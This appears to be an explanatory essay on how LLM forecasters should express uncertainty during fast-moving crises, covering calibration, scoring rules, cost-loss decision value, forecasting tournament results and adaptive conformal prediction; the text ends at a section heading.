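# Should AI forecasting systems widen their uncertainty or abstain during fast-moving crises?

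## What a forecast says about uncertainty, and what a crisis changes

An LLM forecaster is a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude), usually with a news search attached, that gives probabilities or ranges for future events. In late 2026 the best of these systems forecast elections, interest rates and wars about as accurately as the most skilled people. That record comes mostly from ordinary questions asked in uneventful weeks. People disagree about what these systems should do when a government is falling or an epidemic has just begun.

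Suppose ministers are resigning by the hour, and someone asks an LLM forecaster whether the prime minister will leave office within 30 days. The system could give a probability, say 60%. It could give a more cautious one, such as 35%, which is closer to how often prime ministers leave in any given month. It could decline to give a probability. Or it could give 60% and say that the forecast is valid only until noon tomorrow.

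### Grading a forecast

Whether the prime minister survives is, by itself, very weak evidence of whether the system's 60% forecast was good. We have to judge a forecaster on many forecasts, and one way is to check calibration. If a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, about 70 should happen.

Calibration is easy to achieve, though. Suppose prime ministers leave office in 4% of all 30-day periods. Someone who answers 4% every time, even during a party revolt, is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. Their forecasts lack sharpness, which is the distance between a forecast and the base rate (how often events of this kind happen, ignoring the details of the case). A sharper forecaster might look at 1,000 such periods, give 60% to the 50 that look dangerous, and give about 1% to the other 950. If 30 of the 50 and 10 of the 950 end in a departure, this forecaster is also calibrated,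 and much more useful.

The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% for something that happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. In the example above, the person who always answers 4% averages 0.038, and the sharper forecaster averages 0.022.

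Some questions ask for a quantity, such as how far the currency will fall this month. The usual score for these forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which in effect takes a Brier score at every possible threshold (a fall of more than 1%, more than 2%, and so on) and adds them up. Lower is again better. If someone forecasts a fall of exactly 10% and the currency falls 14%, the CRPS is 4, the size of the miss. A forecast spread evenly from 8% to 16% would score about 1.2. But the spread forecast does worse when the exact one is right. If the currency had fallen exactly 10%, the spread forecast would still have scored about 1.2, while the exact forecast would have scored a perfect 0.

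Coverage is a cruder check on ranges. About 90 in 100 outcomes should fall inside their 90% intervals. If only 70 do, the intervals are too narrow. As with calibration, good coverage is easy to achieve with useless forecasts, since a range from "no change" to "total collapse" covers almost every outcome.

### Doubt about the event and doubt about the forecaster

Suppose that, given everything anyone could know today, the prime minister has a chance *q* of leaving within the month. A forecaster who states the probability *p* can then expect a Brier score of

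*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term is uncertainty about the event. At *q* = 50% it equals 0.25, and no forecaster can expect a better score than that. The second term is the forecaster's own error. Stating 80% when the real chance is 50% adds 0.09. A crisis can raise either term. If a confidence vote depends on two undecided legislators, scores will get worse even if the forecaster is as good as ever, so bad scores in a crisis do not by themselves show that the forecaster's own error has grown.

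Nobody observes *q*, so a forecaster has to guess at its own reliability. It can include that guess in its forecast. Suppose the analysis points to 60%, but there is a one-in-four chance that the analysis is worthless, for instance because it rests on a planted story. In that case, only the base rate of 4% remains. The sensible forecast is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 4% = 46%. This gives the best expected Brier score, provided that the one-in-four estimate is about right.

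But a reader who sees "46%" can't tell from the number alone whether the facts are clear and the vote is close, or the system can no longer forecast the situation reliably. In the first case the reader would prepare for both outcomes, while in the second it may be wiser to look for better information. Much of the disagreement over the four replies is about whether a forecast needs to distinguish these cases.

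### What a crisis changes

During a crisis, more reports arrive, and real evidence such as a resignation letter can improve a forecast. But more of the reports are also false, and outlets copy one another, so one mistaken source can look like twenty independent ones. Precedents are also scarcer. There are thousands of ordinary months in office to count but very few in which half a cabinet resigned within a week, so the base rate depends more on which cases the forecaster counts.

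Forecasts also go out of date faster. A probability issued at nine in the morning may depend on a coalition that has collapsed by noon, so a forecast that was reasonable at nine can be a poor basis for a decision at one. Finally, the stakes rise, which increases the harm from a wrong or missing forecast but does not change how likely the prime minister is to leave office.

These changes do not all affect forecasts in the same direction, so forecasts may not get worse on balance. Testing whether they do requires a definition of "crisis" that doesn't depend on the outcome. If an analyst picks out the weeks in which something astonishing happened, forecasts for those weeks will look poor because the weeks were chosen for their surprises. News flux, the rate at which new reports bearing on a question arrive, avoids this problem because anyone can measure it before the outcome is known. An analyst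 counts the distinct reports from the past day, leaving out copies of the same wire story, and compares the total with the normal daily count for that question. If a search on the prime minister usually turns up 6 distinct reports a day and today turns up 90, flux is 15 times its normal level.

Flux doesn't always track uncertainty. A royal funeral produces a great deal of flux and almost no uncertainty, and a coup plot may produce no flux until the coup begins. Flux also doesn't measure stakes, which someone has to judge separately. Below, "crisis" means a situation with both high flux and high stakes.

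### How an LLM forecaster works

The work starts with a search. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), the system made by the company Cassi breaks the question into sub-questions, writes search queries for them, retrieves current material and filters it for relevance and recency. For the question about the prime minister, a sub-question might be how many legislators it takes to force a leadership vote. A language model then reasons over the filtered material. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform that runs dozens of simple bots for comparison, prompts the model to write down the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario for No and one for Yes before giving a probability. Because the same model can give different numbers on different runs, each bot forecasts five times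 and combines the results. More elaborate systems combine several different models, and Cassi's uses an additional model to review the reasoning and produce the final number. Some developers add a last step, recalibration, which adjusts the probability statistically. *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* reports that in the AIA Forecaster, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, this step corrects language models' tendency to hedge towards 50%.

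This process is fast and cheap. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8. It gave a probability of 7%, with 212 sources. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a skilled human forecaster gave 5–10%.

Several of these steps rest on assumptions that may not hold in a crisis. When news is coming in quickly, a filter that favours recent material will favour the reports that people have had the least time to check. The Metaculus prompt includes advice to give the status quo extra weight because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is sound general advice, since 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the platform's spring 2026 tournament resolved No, but its premise is in question during a cabinet revolt.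 A correction for hedging moves probabilities away from 50%, for example from 70% to 78%. If developers fitted it to ordinary questions, it could make an overconfident crisis forecast more overconfident. These steps are where one would first look for failures in a crisis, but they don't show that the systems do fail.

### Where these systems stand in late 2026

The cleanest comparison between bots and people comes from FutureEval, a tournament series in which Metaculus gives the same questions to bots and to its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their track records. The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question, equivalent to the difference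 between giving 50% and 49.87% to the right answer. The p-value was 0.935, meaning that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 93.5% of the time. A year earlier, the gap was 20 points, which was too large to attribute to chance.

Parity holds only for the best systems. The team of all 274 bots, by Wilson's figures, trailed the Pros by 12 points, and four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot. An average gap near zero can also hide large differences on particular questions. In the spring season, when the gap was 1.25 points, Metaculus found that the Pros had done better on 64% of the questions, while many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. A team could lose badly on the few questions about collapsing governments and still tie on average.

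ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead. By July 2026, the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters, and Cassi's system was the closest (p = 0.41). Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the scores on an index where answering 50% to every question earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100: superforecasters 68.9, the best AI 68.8, and ordinary people 62.8. All three are far from perfect foresight, even in normal conditions. A forecaster could score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9% to every event that later happened and 31.1% to every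 event that did not.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a stake in the matter, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* (July 2026) points out that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. It adds that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, which raises the question of how much forecasting such a system does by itself. The first objection is fair, and the Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its extrapolation from 2024 gets less reliable with time. But neither objection applies much to FutureEval, where the Pros make new forecasts each season and the bots cannot see them. Good Judgment itself cited the Pros' "large margin" there as evidence for the human side, but that margin has since disappeared.

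The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest open to people and bots. Humans took the top two places in spring 2026. Forecasters on the platform then gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup, as Astral Codex Ten noted in July. In September an AI won the Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Luck matters a lot because each season has only about fifty questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) compares such placings to exhibition results, even though he works with one of the competing AI companies and would have good reason to promote them.

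So parity on ordinary questions looks real, but whether it extends to crises is less clear, partly because of how the tournaments work. In the spring FutureEval season, each question stayed open to the bots for 90 minutes, and Metaculus scored the forecast standing at the close. The scores therefore don't measure how well a forecast holds up by the next morning. Metaculus also ranked bots by the sum of their scores, so skipping questions could lower a bot's rank. One bot whose average would have placed it in the top five came 41st because it had answered only 51 of the 297 questions. The results are broken down by question format, with no separate figure for questions on which the news was moving fast.

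Many superforecasters suspect that such a figure would be unflattering to AI. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that they rate AI highly on weather, sports and finance, and lower on geopolitical judgment where data is sparse. They compete with AI forecasters and so are not neutral judges, but they are right that data is sparse in a case like a cabinet revolt.

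Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, treats top-level performance on traditional questions as settled and says the remaining task is to learn how it declines on other kinds. His examples include conditional questions (if this party wins, will the market crash?) and the progress of AI itself. AI progress is the example most like a crisis, because it is fast and precedents are poor guides. In summer 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, among the most famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. One such miss is weak evidence of poor calibration, because events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty. But Alexander reports that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and chance alone would not usually produce errors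 in the same direction each time.

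## The case for answering as usual

People from forecasting tournaments tend to think the question about the prime minister needs no special treatment, because a probability already expresses uncertainty. If a cabinet revolt makes the outcome harder to foresee, the forecaster should give a less extreme probability and update it when the news changes.

Much of this tradition goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who co-founded Good Judgment. His team won a series of forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Some of the questions were about crises. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) mentions the possible collapse of the Assad regime and the bond markets during the Greek debt crisis. Forecasters answered these questions with probabilities, as they did all the others.

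Advice to forecasters also supports answering as usual. Tetlock and Gardner (2015), in *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters*, write that "Nothing is 100% 'unique'", so even a strange event belongs to some class of similar events that a forecaster can count. The best forecasters usually change their estimates in small steps, such as from 40% to 35%, but they also "know how to jump" when strong evidence arrives. In Axios' *The superforecasting guide to accurately predicting the coronavirus* (2020), Good Judgment's chief executive, Warren Hatch, complains about experts who make "one-and-done forecasts" in a fast-changing situation. The Metaculus ranking can also penalise forecasters for skipping questions.

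Tetlock and Gardner do allow forecasters to abstain from some questions. Their first commandment is to skip those on which even good statistical models do no better than guessing, such as trying in 2015 to name the winner of the 2028 US presidential election. But they also count failing to predict something predictable as an error. A confidence vote due on Thursday would rarely be that unpredictable, even in a chaotic week.

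### Why honest probabilities score best

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if no report has a better expected score than what the forecaster believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper because its error term, (*p* − *q*)², is zero only when the stated probability *p* equals the probability *q* that the forecaster believes.

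Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. Suppose a tournament penalized forecasters by the gap between their probability and the outcome, without squaring it. Someone who believes the prime minister has a 60% chance of leaving would expect a penalty of 0.48 for answering 60% but only 0.40 for answering 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

By the same algebra, adding caution to a calibrated forecast worsens its average score. When a calibrated forecaster gives 60%, the event happens 60% of the time, and the average Brier score is 0.24. If an operator replaces every 60% with 35%, the average rises to 0.24 + 0.25², or about 0.30. Any other replacement would also raise it. Doubts about the analysis don't change this, because an honest forecaster has already included them, as in the forecast that fell from 60% to 46%. Cutting the 46% to 30% because "this is a crisis" would count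 the same doubt twice.

Vagueness also reduces accuracy. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts from Tetlock's tournaments to see how much accuracy they lost. Rounding to three levels, like the low, moderate and high confidence of intelligence reports, made superforecasters' Brier scores 55% worse on the median question. For all forecasters together, the figure was 7%. Most of the loss was on extreme probabilities, though. With seven levels, superforecasters' scores were 32% worse on probabilities near 0% or 100% and only 1% worse on those near 50%. If honest forecasts in a crisis are mostly near 50%, precision matters less there than it did in the tournaments.

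One result in the same data favours caution. For forecasters as a whole, simply rounding the most extreme probabilities to milder ones improved the score on the median question by 0.5%, probably because many of them had been overconfident.

### What a forecast is worth to someone who has to act

A better score does not guarantee a better decision. Meteorologists connect the two with the cost-loss model. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces this model to the 1920s. A user can pay a cost *C* for protection, or go without and lose *L* if the event happens. If the event has probability *q*, going without protection costs *qL* on average, so the user should pay for protection whenever *q* exceeds *C*/*L*.

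Suppose a company imports goods through a port that closes because of unrest in one week out of ten. Diverting a shipment costs $20,000 and having it stuck costs $100,000, so the company should divert when the chance of closure is above 20%. Without a forecast, it knows only the base rate of 10%, so it never diverts and loses an average of $10,000 a week.

Now the company gets calibrated forecasts, which are 5% in six weeks out of seven and 40% in the other. It diverts only in the 40% weeks, and its average cost falls to

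6/7 × 5 + 1/7 × 20 ≈ 7.1

Perfect foresight would reduce the cost to 2, so the forecasts achieve a little over a third of the possible saving. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1977 that calibrated probabilities beat relying on the base rate whatever the ratio of cost to loss. (In a simple example like this one, some users would break even, such as those who need a probability above 40% before they act.)

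Extra caution could reduce this benefit. Suppose the forecaster moves every probability halfway to the base rate, so 40% becomes 25%. Our importer still diverts and loses nothing. But a competitor that pays 30 for a diversion should divert only when the probability is above 30%. With the original forecasts, it would divert at 40%, for an average cost of 8.6. With the cautious forecasts, it never diverts, and its average cost rises to 10. The forecaster usually can't know which users it is hurting, because their thresholds differ so much. Richardson lists estimates of 0.125 for gritting winter roads, 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards.

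Higher stakes should also lower the threshold for acting, while the forecast stays the same. If a stuck shipment would cost 500, the importer should divert whenever the forecast probability is above 4%, which includes the weeks when it is 5%.

Tetlock and colleagues want forecasters to supply accurate probabilities and policymakers to decide when to raise the alarm. They illustrate this with hypothetical figures based on tournament results. To catch half of all threats, a government would have to accept false alarms in 16% of harmless cases with superforecasters and 31% with ordinary forecasters. To catch 84% of threats, it could act on lower probabilities from the same superforecasters and accept false alarms in 50% of harmless cases. A government can't properly weigh missed threats against false alarms if its forecasters have already shifted their probabilities to be on the safe side.

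### When the forecasts are not calibrated

All of this requires the system to be calibrated on crisis questions, which a good overall record doesn't guarantee. Suppose a system gives each of 1,000 events in a year a 70% chance. Of the 950 ordinary events, 71% happen, but only half of the 50 crisis events do. About 70% of all the events happen, so an annual check of the overall rate would miss the system's overconfidence in crises.

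Suppose unrest now spreads unnoticed by the forecaster's sources, and the port closes in 30% of the weeks when the forecaster gives a 5% chance of closure. The 40% forecasts are still accurate. An importer who follows the forecasts does nothing in the "5%" weeks, and the average cost rises to 6/7 × 30 + 1/7 × 20 ≈ 28.6. Whether this is worse than having no forecast depends on what the importer would have done without one.

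| What the importer does | Average cost when the forecasts are calibrated | Average cost when "5%" means 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the forecasts | 7.1 | 28.6 |
| Never diverts | 10 | 31.4 |
| Diverts every week | 20 | 20 |
| Tosses a coin each week | 15 | 25.7 |

An importer who has no forecast and still relies on the old base rate never diverts, and does even worse than one who follows the forecasts. But tossing a coin is better than following the forecasts, and an importer who has noticed the trouble and diverts every shipment pays only 20.

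*Decisions, decisions*, from the European weather centre ECMWF, advises users to go by the base rate when a forecast has negative value. Here the base rate has risen to 31%, and the advice works only if an importer uses that new rate, which may take many weeks to discover. Moving the forecast towards the old base rate would not help either, since it would raise the 5% to at most 10%, still well below the importer's threshold.

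Smaller errors can be harmless. In weeks when the forecast is 5%, the importer is right to do nothing unless the port closes in more than 20% of them, four times the stated rate. This fits Murphy's finding that probability forecasts usually kept their advantage even when moderately unreliable. An orchardist whose threshold for acting is near 5% has much less room for error.

Superforecasters made a conspicuous error early in the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance, stupid*, on 20 February 2020 they gave a 3% chance that the World Health Organization would report more than 200,000 cases a month later. Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020) reports that by 13 March they had raised this to 13%, but still gave an 86% chance to a total between 100,000 and 200,000. The count passed 200,000 on 19 March. Constant updating moved the forecast in the right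 direction, but too little and too late for anyone who needed weeks to prepare. A single miss is weak evidence of poor calibration, but Law (2020), in *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19*, oddly counted this forecast as a success because the total had left the predicted range only a day early.

There is a further problem, which calibration doesn't solve. The importer always loses exactly 100, but the losses from a war or an epidemic have no fixed size. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, argue that even an excellent probability of crossing some threshold reveals little about how bad things will be beyond it. If *P*ₓ is the chance that the loss exceeds *x*, then outcomes above a threshold *K* contribute

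*K* × *P*ₖ + ∫ *P*ₓ d*x* (from *K* upwards)

to the expected loss. The first term treats every loss above the threshold as if it were exactly *K*, and the second adds the excess.

If an epidemic has a 5% chance of killing more than 1,000 people, the first term is 50 deaths. The second depends on how quickly larger death tolls become less likely. If *P*ₓ falls in proportion to 1/*x*³, the two terms add up to 75 deaths. If it falls in proportion to 1/*x*¹·¹, they add up to 550, although the 5% forecast is equally correct in both cases. For exponents of 1 or less the sum is infinite, and Taleb and colleagues put both pandemics and wars in that range. The size of the world's population keeps the real figure finite, but the expected toll still depends mostly on disasters that kill far more than 1,000 people.

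Tetlock and colleagues concede that judging extreme risks requires forecasts of the whole range of outcomes, and they expect the benefits of their methods to shrink towards zero as events get rarer. As of 2022, nobody had tested how well their teams could adapt to such risks. But they argue that people who raise an alarm without giving a probability are relying on an unstated one, because otherwise any frightening story would justify any precaution. That seems right, and it means that a system asked about an epidemic should forecast the number of deaths as a full distribution, which it can do without a special rule for crises.

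Taleb and colleagues also ask what anyone would do differently if the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea went from 15% to 17%. In the cost-loss model, the change matters only to users whose thresholds lie between those two numbers, and there may be few of them. Tetlock and colleagues offer a more favourable example, in which warning signs in late 2019 lead a president to raise the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. Many users would have thresholds within that range.

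### What people would use instead

People have to make decisions in a crisis whether or not anyone gives them a probability. If an LLM forecaster doesn't answer, they will turn to rumours, pundits or their own guesses. Friedman and colleagues describe how the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30% before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. In their written report to President Kennedy, the Joint Chiefs gave no number and wrote that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

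During the COVID-19 pandemic, the foundation Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment to publish forecasts, hoping to help health officials and the public plan better. Few people can commission such work. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a team of human superforecasters would take weeks to answer a question and charge tens of thousands of dollars. Most users of an LLM forecaster would therefore have no careful forecast without it.

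The alternative isn't always worse, though. In May 2020 Anthony Fauci, a leading US health official, said there was a "good chance" of a vaccine by the end of the year. Law interviewed a superforecaster who respected Fauci but thought mid-2021 was more realistic. US regulators authorised the first vaccine in December 2020.

The main worry about the argument from need is that people may trust a wrong number over their own better judgement. An importer who has seen shuttered shops near the port might consider diverting a shipment, then decide against it because the forecast is 5%. If many companies use the same system, they will all leave their goods in the same port in the same week.

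Scott Alexander expects precise probabilities to be more persuasive when they come from an AI than from a person. But when two systems put the chance of an AI treaty he supports at 1% and 2.2%, he decided that the question was probably outside their competence. Finding out how much people defer to such systems takes experiments, not anecdotes like this one. Harford adds that working out a forecast makes experts and decision makers think a problem through together, and that they may skip this if a machine gives them the answer.

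The harm from trusting a wrong forecast depends on what the user already knows. Someone following a coup from another continent probably knows little that the system doesn't, so even a mediocre forecast may improve on their guess. A port manager or a local doctor may know something that hasn't reached the news, so they need to see the reasons behind the forecast. If the system explains that it gave 5% because it assumed the dockworkers were still at work, a manager who knows they walked out this morning can disregard the forecast.

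## The case for widening the stated uncertainty

A forecasting system usually sets the width of its ranges based on its past errors, most of which come from quieter times. When errors suddenly grow, those ranges are too narrow.

Suppose an LLM forecaster predicts an exchange rate one week ahead, and 90% of its past errors have been smaller than 4%. It reports its best estimate plus or minus 4% as a 90% range. Then the government falls, and errors become three times as large. If they follow a bell curve, the "90%" range now contains the outcome only about 42% of the time. A company that holds just enough foreign currency for the worst case in the range will often run out. To contain 90% of outcomes again, the range has to widen to plus or minus 12%.

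Supporters of widening argue that a system's forecasts are no longer calibrated during a fast-moving crisis, so they can accept that adding caution to a calibrated forecast makes it worse. People can also set a fixed rule for the widening in advance, so nobody has to decide in the middle of a coup whether the system's usual margins still apply.

### Setting a range from past errors

Conformal prediction is a family of rules that set the width of a forecast range from the forecaster's own past errors. It works with any forecaster because it needs only the forecasts and the outcomes. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) explains the standard version and adapts it to changing conditions.

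In the standard version, the operator collects some forecasts, say 99, that played no part in building the system. The operator measures how far each one was from the outcome, sorts the errors by size, and uses the 90th smallest as the margin for the next forecast. If that error is 4%, the next range is the system's best estimate plus or minus 4%.

If the next error comes from the same process as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any place when all 100 are ranked by size. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the outcome falls inside the range. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the forecaster is bad, although a bad forecaster's ranges will be wide.

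But it assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A crisis breaks this assumption by causing a distribution shift, a change in the process being forecast. The margin then responds slowly. If it is set at the 90th smallest of 99 past errors, it is also the tenth largest, so it stays at an ordinary size until ten unusually large errors have entered the record. With weekly forecasts, that takes at least ten weeks.

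### Letting the range adapt

Gibbs and Candès's method, adaptive conformal inference, speeds this up by changing which past error sets the margin. The operator chooses a target miss rate *a*, which is 0.10 for a 90% range. The method also keeps a working level *a*(*t*), which starts at the target and changes after every outcome:

*a*(*t* + 1) = *a*(*t*) + *g* × (*a* − err(*t*))

Here err(*t*) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and *g* is a step size that the operator chooses. At a level of 0.10, the margin covers 90% of past errors, and at 0.01 it covers 99%.

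With *a* = 0.10 and *g* = 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss, the right proportion for a 90% range. Suppose the government falls and the system misses three times in a row.

| Forecast | Level | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 90% | Miss |
| 2 | 0.055 | 94.5% | Miss |
| 3 | 0.01 | 99% | Miss |
| 4 | −0.035 | Unlimited | Hit |
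| 5 to 11 | −0.03 rising to 0 | Unlimited | Seven hits |
| 12 | 0.005 | 99.5% | |

After the third miss the level is below zero, so the range would have to cover more than 100% of past errors. No finite range can do that, so the method returns an unlimited one that allows any exchange rate, which amounts to abstaining. An unlimited range can't miss, so the level rises again, but the system needs eight hits to get back above zero. If the forecasts are weekly, the system gives no usable range for two months, and the first one after that is still extremely wide.

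A smaller step size avoids this but makes the method slow to respond. Gibbs and Candès use 0.005 in their tests. At that size, three misses in a row lower the level only to 0.0865, which corresponds to a 91% range, and the range would become unlimited only after 23 misses in a row. Such a system would hardly widen its ranges during a crisis that lasts a few weeks.

### What the guarantee covers

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee that holds however the world behaves, even if an opponent picks the outcomes. Over a long enough period, the share of misses approaches the target. The proof relies on the fact that the level can't wander far. Below 0 the range is unlimited and can't miss, so the level has to rise. Above 1 the range is empty and always misses, so the level has to fall. Since misses and hits move the level by fixed amounts, a level that stays within limits keeps the number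 of misses within limits too. If the level starts at *a*₁, then after *T* forecasts the gap between the actual and the target miss rate is at most

(max{*a*₁, 1 − *a*₁} + *g*) / (*T* × *g*)

In the example this equals 19/*T*. After 100 forecasts, the system could still have missed 29% of the time. The bound on the gap shrinks to one percentage point only after 1,900 forecasts, or more than 36 years of weekly forecasting. With the smaller step size it takes 18,100 forecasts. Real performance is usually much better than this worst case, but the guarantee is about the long-run average, so a system with the smaller step size could miss every week of a ten-week crisis and still satisfy it.

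No method can remove this limitation. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, point out that guaranteeing coverage at a particular moment, with no assumptions about the data, would require infinitely wide ranges. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether adaptive ranges remain reliable during a crisis.

### Tests on share prices and an election

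Gibbs and Candès first tested their method on the volatility of share prices, measured as the square of each day's percentage change. The forecasts came from GARCH, a standard model in finance that already expects larger movements after a shock. It calculates the expected squared change, σ², from the previous day's squared change *V* and its own previous estimate:

σ²(*t*) = ω + τ*V*(*t* − 1) + βσ²(*t* − 1)

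The constants ω, τ and β come from past data. Suppose they are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.85, and a share normally moves by about 1% a day. After a 5% fall, σ² rises from 1 to 0.05 + 0.1 × 25 + 0.85 × 1 = 3.4. The typical daily movement rises to 1.8%, and a 90% range for the next day's price change widens from about ±1.6% to ±3%. On average, the increase in σ² halves about every 14 trading days. GARCH responds to the size of a surprise, while the adaptive rule responds only to whether the outcome was outside the range. Neither would have widened the range for the day of the fall.

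Gibbs and Candès refitted the GARCH model every day to the previous 1,250 trading days, about five years, and put 90% ranges around its volatility forecasts. The adaptive ranges performed well for all 12 companies' shares they examined. The paper's main comparison shows four shares for which ranges with a fixed level clearly failed. For one of them, the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed method's coverage fell well below 90% during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's did not.

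This is encouraging, but each coverage figure is an average over 500 trading days. Even if the adaptive ranges had missed on all ten trading days of the worst fortnight, the average would have fallen by only about two percentage points. The test shows that the method can recover from a shock and stay reliable over a turbulent couple of years, but it is much weaker evidence of how the method performs in the first days of a shock.

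The result also depended on dividing each error by the volatility that GARCH had forecast, so that an error of a given size counted for less when that forecast was high. Without this adjustment, coverage swung much more widely. The same issue arises for an LLM forecaster that answers many kinds of questions. An error of two percentage points is small for an exchange rate in a currency crisis but huge for next month's inflation in Switzerland, so an operator can't put both in the same record without adjusting them first.

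The second test used the 2020 US presidential election, when *The Washington Post* used a conformal method to predict the vote in counties that had not finished counting. These counties differ from early reporters because eastern counties tend to report before western ones, and small rural counties before large cities. Gibbs and Candès recreated the main parts of the newspaper's method to predict Joe Biden's votes in about 3,000 counties, ordered by time zone and randomly within each zone. Measured over 300 counties at a time, coverage stayed at about 90% with the adaptive rule but dropped sharply with a fixed level whenever the count reached a new time zone.

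The order of the counties was simulated, and the real order would have mixed several kinds of change. Still, this test is closer to a sudden crisis than the first test, because conditions changed abruptly. The method was also given each county's result before making the next prediction, an advantage few crisis forecasters have.

### Choosing how fast to react

The right step size depends on how quickly conditions are changing, which nobody knows in advance. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2023) therefore runs eight copies of the rule at once, with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128. It averages their eight levels, giving more weight to the copies that have done best recently. If a quiet period ends suddenly, the fast-reacting copies start to do better and get more weight.

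When the researchers repeated the share-price test, the new method's coverage again stayed close to 90%. A rival method that gave old and recent performance similar weight did about as well on most of the data, but adjusted slowly when Fannie Mae's volatility jumped. The researchers also tested the new method on one-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 cases. They show results for four large urban counties in the United States, chosen because their data had no gaps. Each county had several waves of infection. The new method's coverage, averaged over about 200 days at a time, stayed near 90%, while the fixed method's coverage swung widely in some counties and was consistently off target in others.

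Gibbs and Candès sorted their share-price forecasts by level, the setting that controls how wide each range is, and found coverage close to 90% in most groups. For share prices, this answers critics' suggestion that adaptive methods might reach 90% on average by alternating between ranges that are far too narrow and far too wide, without ever giving a sensible one. If that were happening, ranges would cover too much when the level was low and too little when it was high. The method had thousands of daily share-price outcomes over which to stabilize, so the result may not hold for shorter series.

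When Angelopoulos and colleagues used the original rule to forecast Amazon's share price, the result was closer to what the critics feared. With a step size of 0.1, coverage was very close to 90%, but only because the rule often returned infinite ranges. At that step size, two misses in a row are enough to produce an infinite range.

### Ranges for COVID-19 deaths

To avoid infinite ranges, Angelopoulos and colleagues adjust the margin itself instead of the level. If the margin is *q*, then

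*q*(*t* + 1) = *q*(*t*) + *g* × (err(*t*) − *a*)

*g* is usually a tenth of the largest recent error. If that error is 10% in the exchange-rate example, *g* is one percentage point, so a miss widens the margin by 0.9 points and a hit narrows it by 0.1. Three misses in a row widen it from 4% to 6.7%, which still leaves a usable range.

The full method, conformal PID control, takes its name and structure from the controllers used in devices such as thermostats. The rule above is the first of its three parts. The second keeps a running total of past misses and widens the margin further when there have been too many. The third is a separate model that predicts how large the forecaster's next errors will be, so that the range can widen before a miss.

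They tested it on four-week-ahead forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in California. The original forecasts came from an ensemble, a combination of many teams' models, that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used in its official communications. In the winter wave of 2020–21, the ensemble consistently predicted too few deaths. During one ten-week stretch, its 80% ranges contained the actual number of deaths twice, while the adjusted ranges contained it seven times.

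Much of the improvement came from other states' data. The wave reached most states at about the same time, and the model that predicted errors had data from all 50, so it could learn from the ensemble's errors elsewhere and correct the forecasts for California.

This is the best evidence here that automatic widening can help during a crisis, but the test was small, and the researchers ran it after the event with some settings chosen by rule of thumb. They report similar improvements in other states, but those states went through the same wave, so they are not independent trials. The part that predicts errors sometimes made ranges less stable when the errors had no pattern, and the researchers warn against using an off-the-shelf version for high-stakes problems.

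For an LLM forecaster, the closest equivalent would be to compare its errors across related questions. If its forecasts about three ministers in the same government have just proved overconfident, its operator has a reason to widen the stated uncertainty in its forecast about the fourth.

### How economists changed their models after March 2020

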